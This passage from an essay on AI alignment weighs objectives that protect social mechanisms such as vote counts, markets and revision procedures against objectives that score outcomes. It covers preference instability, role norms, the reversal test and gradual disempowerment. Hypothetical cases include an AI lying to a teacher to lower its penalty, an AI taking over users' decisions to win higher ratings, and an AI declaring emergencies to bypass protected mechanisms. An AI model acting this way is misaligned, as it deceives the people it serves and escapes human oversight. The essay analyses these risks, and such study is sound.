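According to Keswani and colleagues, an AI should follow a change in people's preferences if it comes from reflection or from experience with such choices, and ignore it if it comes from tiredness or wandering attention. But the same answers can fit either explanation. People who came to rely on fewer facts may have worked out what they really care about, or they may have been bored by the fourth session. Those who kept reweighing the facts may have been answering carelessly, or treating each patient as a separate case. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show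 which explanation is right, so researchers also need to ask people for their reasons.

When Keswani and colleagues trained a model on each person's answers, its error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the least stable group than for the most stable. In three of four tests, predictions for the least stable group also got worse over time. A hospital that asked its staff once and then automated their answers would serve some of them badly within days, and it wouldn't know whether to update the system because their preferences had changed or wait because they were only tired.

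### Agreeing on a procedure instead of an answer

If an AI can't easily tell which of a person's opinions to follow, it might instead follow a procedure for forming opinions. This would also help when people disagree with each other. In a survey of about 1,000 US workers on the online platform Mechanical Turk, about 20% strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral and about 45% strongly disagreed. More than 80% thought they were unlikely to change their minds about such questions within ten years.

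The researchers then asked about seven methods of choosing social policy, such as leaving it to elected representatives, holding a debate between well-meaning experts, or thinking for a very long time. For each, they asked whether a good policy is one that the method produces. On average, respondents viewed all seven favourably, and more so when they imagined a future society of brilliant, kind and well-educated people using them. Support fell when respondents imagined that the method reached the opposite of their own view, and fell further when the subject was abortion. Even then, average support stayed positive for every method except asking friends and family.

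This is close to a direct test of mechanism preservation, since respondents accepted a procedure together with a result they disliked. But people in surveys tend to agree with the statements they are shown, and they lose nothing by accepting defeat in an imaginary society. Most respondents also expected each method to lead towards their own views, and those who expected this most tended to support the method more. As with Swiss voting rights, it is hard to separate the value of the procedure from the results people hope to get from it.

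A later survey, conducted shortly before the release of ChatGPT, asked 1,000 Americans about AI directly. It described a personal assistant, a government adviser and a robot employee, and offered five ways of choosing their instructions. Letting the company decide was very unpopular for all three. Following the user's values did well for the assistant and the robot, but not for the adviser, which helps write laws. The instruction that did best overall was for the AI to consider many possible outcomes and take the action it believes best for society.

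The researchers count that last instruction as a reflection procedure and take its popularity as an encouraging sign. But it is a strange example, because no person does any of the reflecting and the instruction promises the best outcome, which few people would turn down. Another option, asking a wide range of people what they prefer, is much closer to a procedure in which citizens take part. The survey is therefore better evidence that people distrust companies than that they want an AI to defer to collective reflection.

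### The case for leaving disagreements to people

Some alignment researchers with conservative views object to the whole idea of an AI that settles disagreements. Their argument, from 2025, goes roughly like this:

1. The usual plans for AI aim to satisfy everyone's preferences and to find solutions that nobody minds.
2. From that standpoint, every limit that hurts and every lasting disagreement is a fault to remove.
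3. But loyalty, discipline and personal growth depend on limits that sometimes hurt, and arguing about how to live is part of what gives shared life its meaning.
4. An AI should therefore help communities to argue and to keep their norms, and should not make the argument unnecessary.

They borrow the third step partly from theorists of agonistic democracy, who hold that institutions should contain conflict rather than end it. They also compare norms to family rules. A child has a fair case for staying up late one evening, but the exception then becomes a precedent. Once most ten-year-olds have smartphones, a parent who refuses to buy one looks cruel. An AI that granted each reasonable request could gradually weaken a rule without anyone deciding to abolish it. A mechanism penalty might miss this as well, since no single exception changes much.

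Critics replied that the argument rests on a misreading of its main target, *coherent extrapolated volition*. This is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up closer together. He expected many disagreements to shrink under these conditions, but the proposal doesn't depend on that. Where people's wishes still conflict, the AI isn't supposed to choose between them. Critics also said that if efficient conflict resolution destroys human values, then elections, markets and mediation must do so too.

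The conservatives answered that they object to solutions that bypass the people involved. This is a much better argument, and Nozick made the same complaint about the result machine, which would live our lives for us. People who aren't especially conservative could also object on these grounds. A campaigner who has spent twenty years trying to change a law may want to persuade the other side, and may feel cheated if an AI works out a compromise that both sides would eventually have reached.

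Other critics doubted that old norms could survive very capable AI. They argued that people and firms that drop a burdensome rule will outcompete those that keep it. They also argued that people tolerate one another's views partly because they depend on one another, and an AI that needs nobody would have no such reason. The conservatives largely agreed that things are heading this way, but said they were asking which future to aim for and had no plan yet for reaching it. That reply is fair, but it doesn't answer the economic objection.

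### Norms for particular roles

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest a standard that depends less on anyone's current wishes. They argue that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that everyone with a stake in the role should negotiate those norms. People whose values differ can still agree on what an assistant may do, much as patients of different religions can agree on what a doctor may do.

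Roles could also distinguish the two cases with identical ratings, without anyone having to decide whether Bob's earlier or later preferences are his real ones. People who hire a personal trainer expect some pushing, so a trainer's norms would allow the AI to nudge Diana when she is tired. Bob hasn't agreed to that by opening a news app, and the app's norms could forbid the AI from getting him interested in conspiracy theories, even if he came to enjoy them.

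Alice's case is harder because a good assistant should both keep its promises to its user and do what the user asks. A norm could settle the conflict in advance, for instance by letting her cancel the old instruction only after a day's delay. But AI can also influence the preferences of the people who negotiate such norms. If they have spent years with assistants that benefit from lenient rules, they may sincerely ask for lenient rules. The negotiation would then need the same protection as users' preferences.

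## Where preserving mechanisms breaks down

Influenza spreads by a mechanism about as regular as a vote count. Suppose that close contact with an infected person makes someone ill 60% of the time, and that an AI develops a vaccine that cuts this to 10%. If infection were a protected variable, the penalty for changing a mechanism would apply to the vaccine. The gap is 0.5 for people who have had close contact and 0 for those who haven't, so the average damage is 0.25, half the damage an AI does by keeping forged ballots ready in case Boris wins.

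A sensible designer would leave infection off the list of mechanisms to preserve, but having to choose gives up part of the approach's appeal. Designers can protect a vote count without knowing who should win, but they have to know that the count deserves protection and that influenza doesn't. Other bad mechanisms are harder to spot. For example, a firm's recruiters may interview 30% of applicants with local surnames and only 15% of equally qualified applicants with foreign ones. Nobody wrote this rule down, but an AI that learned to screen applicants as the firm always had would preserve it. Designers who specify desirable results can make similar mistakes, but an AI rewarded for how well new staff perform would at least have a reason to interview the good applicants whom the recruiters had ignored.

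### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, proposed a way to check whether people favour something only because they already have it. They cite a survey of electricity customers in California. Among customers with reliable service, 60.2% preferred to keep it, and 5.7% preferred the cheaper, less reliable service that other customers had. Among those other customers, 58.3% preferred their own service and 5.8% the more reliable one. The test works for any quantity that can go up or down:

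1. Someone believes that raising the quantity would make things worse overall.
2. Ask whether lowering it would also make things worse.
3. If they say yes, they have to explain why the present level is better than the levels on either side of it.
4. If they can't, status quo bias is a likely explanation.

A long scale usually has few points from which a small move in either direction makes things worse, so it would be a coincidence if the present level happened to be one of them. Here is how the test might apply to four mechanisms:

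| Quantity | If it rose | If it fell | What the test suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that contact leads to infection | Worse | Better | Change it |
| Advantage of having a local surname | Worse | Better | Change it |
| Share of valid ballots that officials count, now 100% | Impossible | Worse | Keep it |
| Voting age, now 18 | Worse, many people think | Worse, many people think | Ask for a reason |

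Only the last row contains anything new. People who want to keep the voting age at 18 have several answers. Bostrom and Ord accept that the burdens of a change can outweigh its benefits, or that a change can be too risky. They also accept that evolution may have tuned some quantities, such as the size of the heart relative to the body. Defenders of old institutions make a similar argument about centuries of trial and error. Bostrom and Ord's doubts about evolution apply to this argument too, since conditions have changed and what survived did not always make people better off.

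Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test for questions about human enhancement, and it is less suited to process preferences. They mostly set aside the view that a situation's value depends on how it came about, so someone who values deciding elections by vote for its own sake hasn't failed the test. The test also requires something that can be increased or decreased, and the choice between electing a mayor and drawing lots isn't a matter of degree. Clarke (2016) argued that the test is useful in fewer circumstances than Bostrom and Ord thought, and that defenders of the status quo have another way to answer it.

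A designer could use reflective endorsement, which doesn't need a scale, by asking which mechanisms people would still want after learning how they work and what they lead to. The surname rule would probably fail this test, especially if the rejected applicants had a say. But other mechanisms have shaped the beliefs and values people use when they reflect, so reflection is a good way to evaluate a hiring rule but a much poorer way to evaluate whatever shaped the people reflecting. Bob the conspiracy theorist, for example, endorses the news feed that converted him, and someone who grew up in a caste system may sincerely endorse caste.

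### Choosing the causal description

Even when people agree on what to protect, they can describe it in more than one way. In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) give the example of 99 people voting on a proposition. The campaign for it can run one, both or neither of two advertisements. A detailed model has a variable for each vote. A coarser model divides the voters into three groups of 33, such as older, wealthy voters, and records only each group's total and which side won. Within each group, the advertisements affect everyone's chance of voting yes in the same way.

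Changing the advertisements in the detailed model and adding up each group's votes gives the same probabilities as changing the advertisements directly in the coarse model. Beckers and Halpern stress that this holds only if nobody intervenes on single votes. It isn't clear what changing the third voter's vote would mean in the coarse model, which doesn't represent individual voters.

An AI could throw away the first group's ballots and draw that group's total at random, using the same probabilities the advertisements would have produced. In the coarse model nothing has changed, because the advertisements still affect the totals and the totals still determine the winner, but in the detailed model 33 people have lost their votes. Whether the AI has damaged the election therefore depends on which model the designer chose.

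A more detailed description solves this case but causes trouble elsewhere. If it includes how each pencil mark becomes a number, replacing a hand count with an equally accurate scanner counts as damage. Designers need to ignore some differences, and research on causal abstraction explains when they safely can. *Comparing Causal Frameworks* (2023) gives an example in which a detailed description distinguishes aspirin doses of 300, 400, 500 and 600 mg, while a coarse one records only whether someone took aspirin. The coarse description is accurate if every dose would have the same effect on the outcome. Similarly, pencil crosses and ink crosses can both count as "voted for Ana" as long as officials treat them alike. If a new scanner misses one pencil cross in five, "voted for Ana" no longer has a single effect, and the designer knows something is wrong.

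This condition rules out inaccurate descriptions, but both models of the 99 voters satisfy it for the advertisements. The designer must also specify which parts of the detailed world make up each coarse variable. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this can remain unsettled even when two models agree exactly on the effects of interventions.

Software that could find the right correspondence would be especially useful for proposals like ARC's that look for mechanisms inside an AI's own model of the world, but there is a serious obstacle. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under fairly weak assumptions, any neural network matches any algorithm if the translation between them can be arbitrarily complex. The paper also reports a test of whether language models with random weights, which had learned nothing,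 matched an algorithm for working out who receives something in a sentence. The test copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts. With a flexible enough translation, the untrained models passed 100% of the time.

Saying that a system "works by the same mechanism" therefore excludes nothing until someone limits which translations are allowed, just as "it has preferences over histories" excluded no behaviour. Allowing only linear translations avoids the problem, although networks seem to store some information nonlinearly. Sutter and colleagues also found that simpler translations were enough as training progressed, which suggests that a simple match is better evidence of a shared mechanism than a complicated one. For human institutions, the terms people already use in their complaints are a better guide to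 what should be preserved. Voters object when someone throws away their ballots, and election law is about ballots, so the ballot is a reasonable unit to protect.

Objectives that score outcomes also depend on descriptions, since someone has to decide whether a chipped vase counts as intact. But they require describing only the actual state of the world, while protecting a mechanism also requires describing everything that could have been different.

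### Gradual disempowerment

A council asks for comments on a new road and promises to do what most of them recommend. Five thousand residents write in, and AI agents working for companies send another 95,000 comments. The council counts them all honestly. The decision depends on the comments exactly as before, so the penalty is zero, but residents now write only 5% of the comments that determine it.

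People can also lose influence over a mechanism without anyone flooding it. Shops stock what customers pay for, so if people spend 60 of the 100 pounds spent in an economy, their wishes largely determine what it produces. If AI-run companies then raise total spending to 1,000 pounds while people still spend 60, the market works as before, but people's share of spending, and with it their influence over production, has fallen to 6%.

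Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argued in *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that something like this could happen across a whole society:

1. Economies, cultures and states have served people partly because they needed people to work and take part.
2. AI replaces people in these roles one by one, as it becomes cheaper or better.
3. The systems then have less reason to serve people, and people have less power to correct them.
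4. Each loss makes others more likely, because economic power affects culture and politics, which in turn affect the economy.
5. The result could be a practically irreversible loss of human influence, even if no AI ever tries to seize power.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a political version in which people keep their voting rights while power moves elsewhere. Human deliberation comes to look inefficient, so institutions delegate more. People then lose the ability to contest decisions, which makes the delegation permanent. David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, told Robert Wiblin that kings became figureheads in a similar way. Britain's tax authority still collects money in the king's name, although the king has little say in how much it collects or where the money goes. Critics objected that English kings lost their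 powers through civil war and the threat of it, which sounds more like a violent takeover. Duvenaud's other example, the English aristocracy, avoids this objection. Aristocrats owned the land and had the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet they mostly missed out on the new wealth.

Tom Davidson, in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, finds the argument for gradual disempowerment much less convincing if AIs do what their owners want. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital and receive the income from AI labour. People would also remain the customers for culture, and would tend to copy others who were visibly doing well. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control. Davidson therefore expects power to concentrate among fewer people. He guesses that everyone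 losing power despite technically aligned AI is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Defenders of the argument replied that ownership is worth only as much as the state that enforces it, that culture shapes what customers want, and that leaders often serve their institutions more than they direct them. One defender imagined two rival teams of people and AIs, of which only the more powerful survives each week, and argued that a team that insists on keeping its people in charge will lose. That conclusion depends heavily on the weaker team being eliminated. If both teams survive, start out equal, and grow by 10% and 9% a week, the slower one still has 38% of their combined power after a year. So the dispute is about how much human control slows a team's growth and how dangerous it is to come second.

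Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that these scenarios include feedback that speeds up the decline but leave out feedback that would slow it, such as protest and organised opposition. Residents who saw their comments swamped would probably complain. Whether complaining helps depends on when they notice and whether anyone still has to listen to them.

Mechanism preservation fails regardless of who is right about this. In the future that Davidson thinks more likely, most people would still have votes but little influence, and an objective that protected only the vote count and the market would still be met. Something similar already happens on a small scale. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the AI assistant Claude. Some users asked for complete romantic messages, with instructions on when to send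 them, and seem to have sent them word for word. These users still decided whether to send the messages, but very little of the content was theirs, and some later regretted sending them ("it wasn't me").

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which a conversation could seriously distort someone's view of reality, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm, because a single conversation seldom shows what the user did next and can't show dependence growing slowly. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) mathematically models the loop that Kulveit and colleagues describe, using an adviser whose influence can grow as people rely on it.

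A designer can respond by protecting more of the chain. The council could accept one comment per resident, and an AI's objective could cover people's influence over production or policy as well as the rule that turns inputs into decisions. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines permanent disempowerment as the loss of both meaningful influence and every realistic means of restoring it, which suggests that an AI might instead put most weight on keeping those means available. However, somebody has to choose how much influence is enough, and that turns part of the objective back into a preference about outcomes. Objectives based on outcomes also need to account for influence, because people could be numerous, rich and satisfied without having any, and that world would score highly on an objective that measured only their welfare.

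### No neutral reference world

A capable AI changes some mechanisms just by being available, which is a problem if the reference world is defined as the world without the AI. Before such systems existed, a brilliant school essay might have earned the top mark 90% of the time. Now it might earn the top mark only 60% of the time, because the teacher suspects that a machine wrote it. An AI that refuses to write essays doesn't remove the suspicion, because the teacher can't tell which pupils asked it.

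The AI could close this gap of 0.3 by falsely convincing the teacher that nobody in the class uses AI. With a weight of 2, the lie reduces its penalty by 0.6 points, so a penalty meant to protect the teacher's judgement rewards deceiving the teacher. If the AI had no way to close the gap, the penalty would be the same for every option and would not affect its choices. The designer could also protect the way facts determine the teacher's beliefs, but would then have to weigh one mechanism against the other.

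Removing the AI from the reference world wouldn't remove its influence either, because people react to what they expect. Jedlička compares this with a bank run, in which customers who believe a bank will fail withdraw their money and make it fail. He uses the term "social singularity" for a social upheaval caused by people expecting that very advanced AI is approaching. It could happen before the technology arrives, or even if it never does. To describe a society untouched by AI, a designer would have to remove the effects of years of expectations about jobs, schools and investments, and nobody knows what that society would look like today.

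Bostrom and Ord's second test shows a related ambiguity in what it means to leave things as they are. In it, a poison enters the water supply and will make everyone slightly less intelligent. Scientists have a safe gene therapy that permanently offsets the damage, and it seems right to use it. Many years later the poison is about to disappear, which will leave people more intelligent than ever. Hardly anyone would add new poison to prevent this. The first decision keeps intelligence at its present level, which fits a starting-state baseline for side-effect penalties, and the second lets events take their course, which fits an inaction baseline. Neither baseline fits both decisions, because people choose the better result each time.

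The best reply is that a reference doesn't have to be neutral, or even to have existed. Under election law, the candidate with the most votes wins, and an AI can check a count against that rule without knowing what the town would have been like without AI. This works well for mechanisms with written rules. For informal ones, such as how people form opinions, the designer has to choose a reference, such as the human tutor that Kanwal and Tran suggest, but people can at least debate that choice openly. Objectives that only score outcomes avoid the problem because they don't need a reference, unless the score depends on people's satisfaction, since AI will have affected what satisfies them.

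### Conflicts between mechanisms

In the reference world, all the protected mechanisms worked side by side, so an AI that could reproduce that world exactly would never have to choose between them. Conflicts arise when something else changes. Imagine that a gang plans to forge an election, and that the AI can find its members only by reading every resident's private messages. The forgery would do damage of 0.5 to the count. Reading the messages would damage the mechanism by which people decide who learns what they write, say by 0.2. If the AI answers for damage that it fails to prevent, it should read the messages whenever

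$$0.5\, w_{\text{count}} > 0.2\, w_{\text{privacy}},$$

that is, unless privacy has more than 2.5 times the weight of the count.

Three residents might think that privacy deserves 1, 1 and 10 times the weight of the count. If the AI uses their average, 4, it should leave the messages alone, but if it uses their median, 1, it should read them. The answer depends on how the AI combines their views, and the residents may disagree about that too.

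A designer could make the AI responsible only for damage it causes. It would then never read the messages, and the forgers might succeed. This rule is probably better for most systems, because towns have police and courts to deal with forgers, and few people want their vote-counting software to do that job. But the rule doesn't remove every conflict. When a 15-year-old asks a medical assistant to keep something from their parents, the assistant has to either respect the child's choice or let the parents exercise theirs.

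Outcome-based objectives face disagreement at least as often as objectives that protect procedures. Protecting procedures may help a little, since people in the survey on social policy still tended to support a procedure when they imagined losing. Societies also have courts and constitutions for settling disputes about procedures, but few have an agreed way to decide what makes life good.

### Institutions that change

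Until 1971, only men could vote in Swiss federal elections. An AI built in 1970 to preserve the way votes determined election results would have treated giving women the vote as damage. Many improvements to institutions would likewise count as damage if judged by the old rules.

Designers could protect the procedure for revising a mechanism instead of the mechanism itself. The Swiss constitution changes by referendum, so an AI that protected the referendum would have accepted the 1971 reform that gave women the federal vote. It would also have accepted the result of 1959, when men rejected the same reform by about two to one. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, the men's assembly kept women out of cantonal votes until the Federal Supreme Court ordered a change in 1990. The people who control a revision procedure sometimes benefit from leaving things alone. Protecting several routes to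 revision, including appeals to a court, would have served the women of Appenzell Innerrhoden better than protecting the assembly alone.

Languages, manners and friendships also change, but they have no formal revision procedure. A designer could update the reference for these every year, so that the AI accepts whatever people have come to do, but this risks slow drift. Suppose that an AI lowers the chance that the candidate with the most votes takes office, starting from 100%, by 2 percentage points a year. Compared with the year before, the gap is always 0.02. After 25 years, the loser of a two-candidate race will take office half the time. The yearly gaps add up to 0.5 with the moving reference and 6.5 with a fixed one, so the moving reference makes the total penalty for the drift 13 times smaller.

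A compromise is to keep the reference fixed for anything with a formal revision procedure and change it only when people use that procedure. For everything else, the reference could move, with a limit on the total drift. The limit would be arbitrary, but it would prevent an AI from dismantling an institution in steps too small to notice.

A fixed list of good outcomes ages even less well. An AI that set out in 1970 to produce that era's ideal society would not have accounted for wishes people developed later. An AI that protects elections and markets at least lets people change the results through new votes and purchases.

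### When the result should win

A hospital requires two doctors to approve a dangerous drug before an automated pharmacy releases it. One doctor is at the bedside, the second is 20 minutes away, and the patient will die within 10 minutes without the drug. Hardly anyone would want the pharmacy to wait. The rule exists to protect patients, so insisting on it here would defeat its purpose.

High stakes alone don't settle whether a patient's survival should outweigh their right to decide. In many countries, if a conscious adult understands the risk and refuses a blood transfusion, the law requires doctors to respect the refusal, even when the patient will probably die. Doctors routinely treat unconscious patients without asking them, but this doesn't overrule a decision, because an unconscious patient isn't making one.

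No study covered here measures how far people would compromise on process for a better result in an emergency. The closest figures come from experiments with small sums, in which participants valued making the choice themselves at an average of 5% of the stakes in one design and 16.7% in another. Applied to medicine, these figures would give sensible answers at the extremes. If the patient's preferred treatment offers a 60% chance of survival and the AI's offers 95%, the AI's is 58% better, far more than either figure, which favors the AI's treatment. If the AI's treatment offers 61%, it is less than 2% better, and the patient should choose. Between these extremes, the answer depends on the exact figure, and nobody should apply figures from small-stakes experiments to hospital decisions.

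The evidence also conflicts on what happens as the stakes rise. In the experiment by Bartling and colleagues, the value of control rose about as fast as the payoffs, whereas a worker's enjoyment counted for about half as much when Collins and colleagues raised the stakes. Control over one's own decisions and another person's enjoyment of their job may well respond differently to higher stakes, in which case a single weight for all processes would be wrong for at least one of them.

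Everyday behaviour is no easier to interpret. Sharma and colleagues found that users rated conversations more positively than usual when the conversations had moderate or severe potential to disempower them. Users may have a robust desire to defer to AI, which Sharma and colleagues mention as one possibility, or they may enjoy flattery and ready-made answers at the time. In either case, an AI trained to maximise these ratings might learn to take over decisions.

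Davidson argues more generally that people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, so refusing to hand decisions to a well-aligned AI could be a grave mistake. This conclusion follows for someone who values processes only as a means, provided that the AI is well aligned and people can tell that it is. Someone who values deciding for its own sake can accept both conditions and still want to know how much better the AI's decisions would be, as the patient choosing between 60% and 61% might.

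Hospitals usually deal with emergencies by writing exceptions into their rules. The pharmacy could release the drug on one signature when a doctor declares an emergency, and a committee could review the case the next day. An AI allowed to declare emergencies itself could bypass every protected mechanism, and one that was campaigning for Ana might conclude that lives depended on her winning. If its objective included only outcomes, it wouldn't even need to declare an emergency. The power to declare one should therefore stay with people who have to explain afterwards why they used it.
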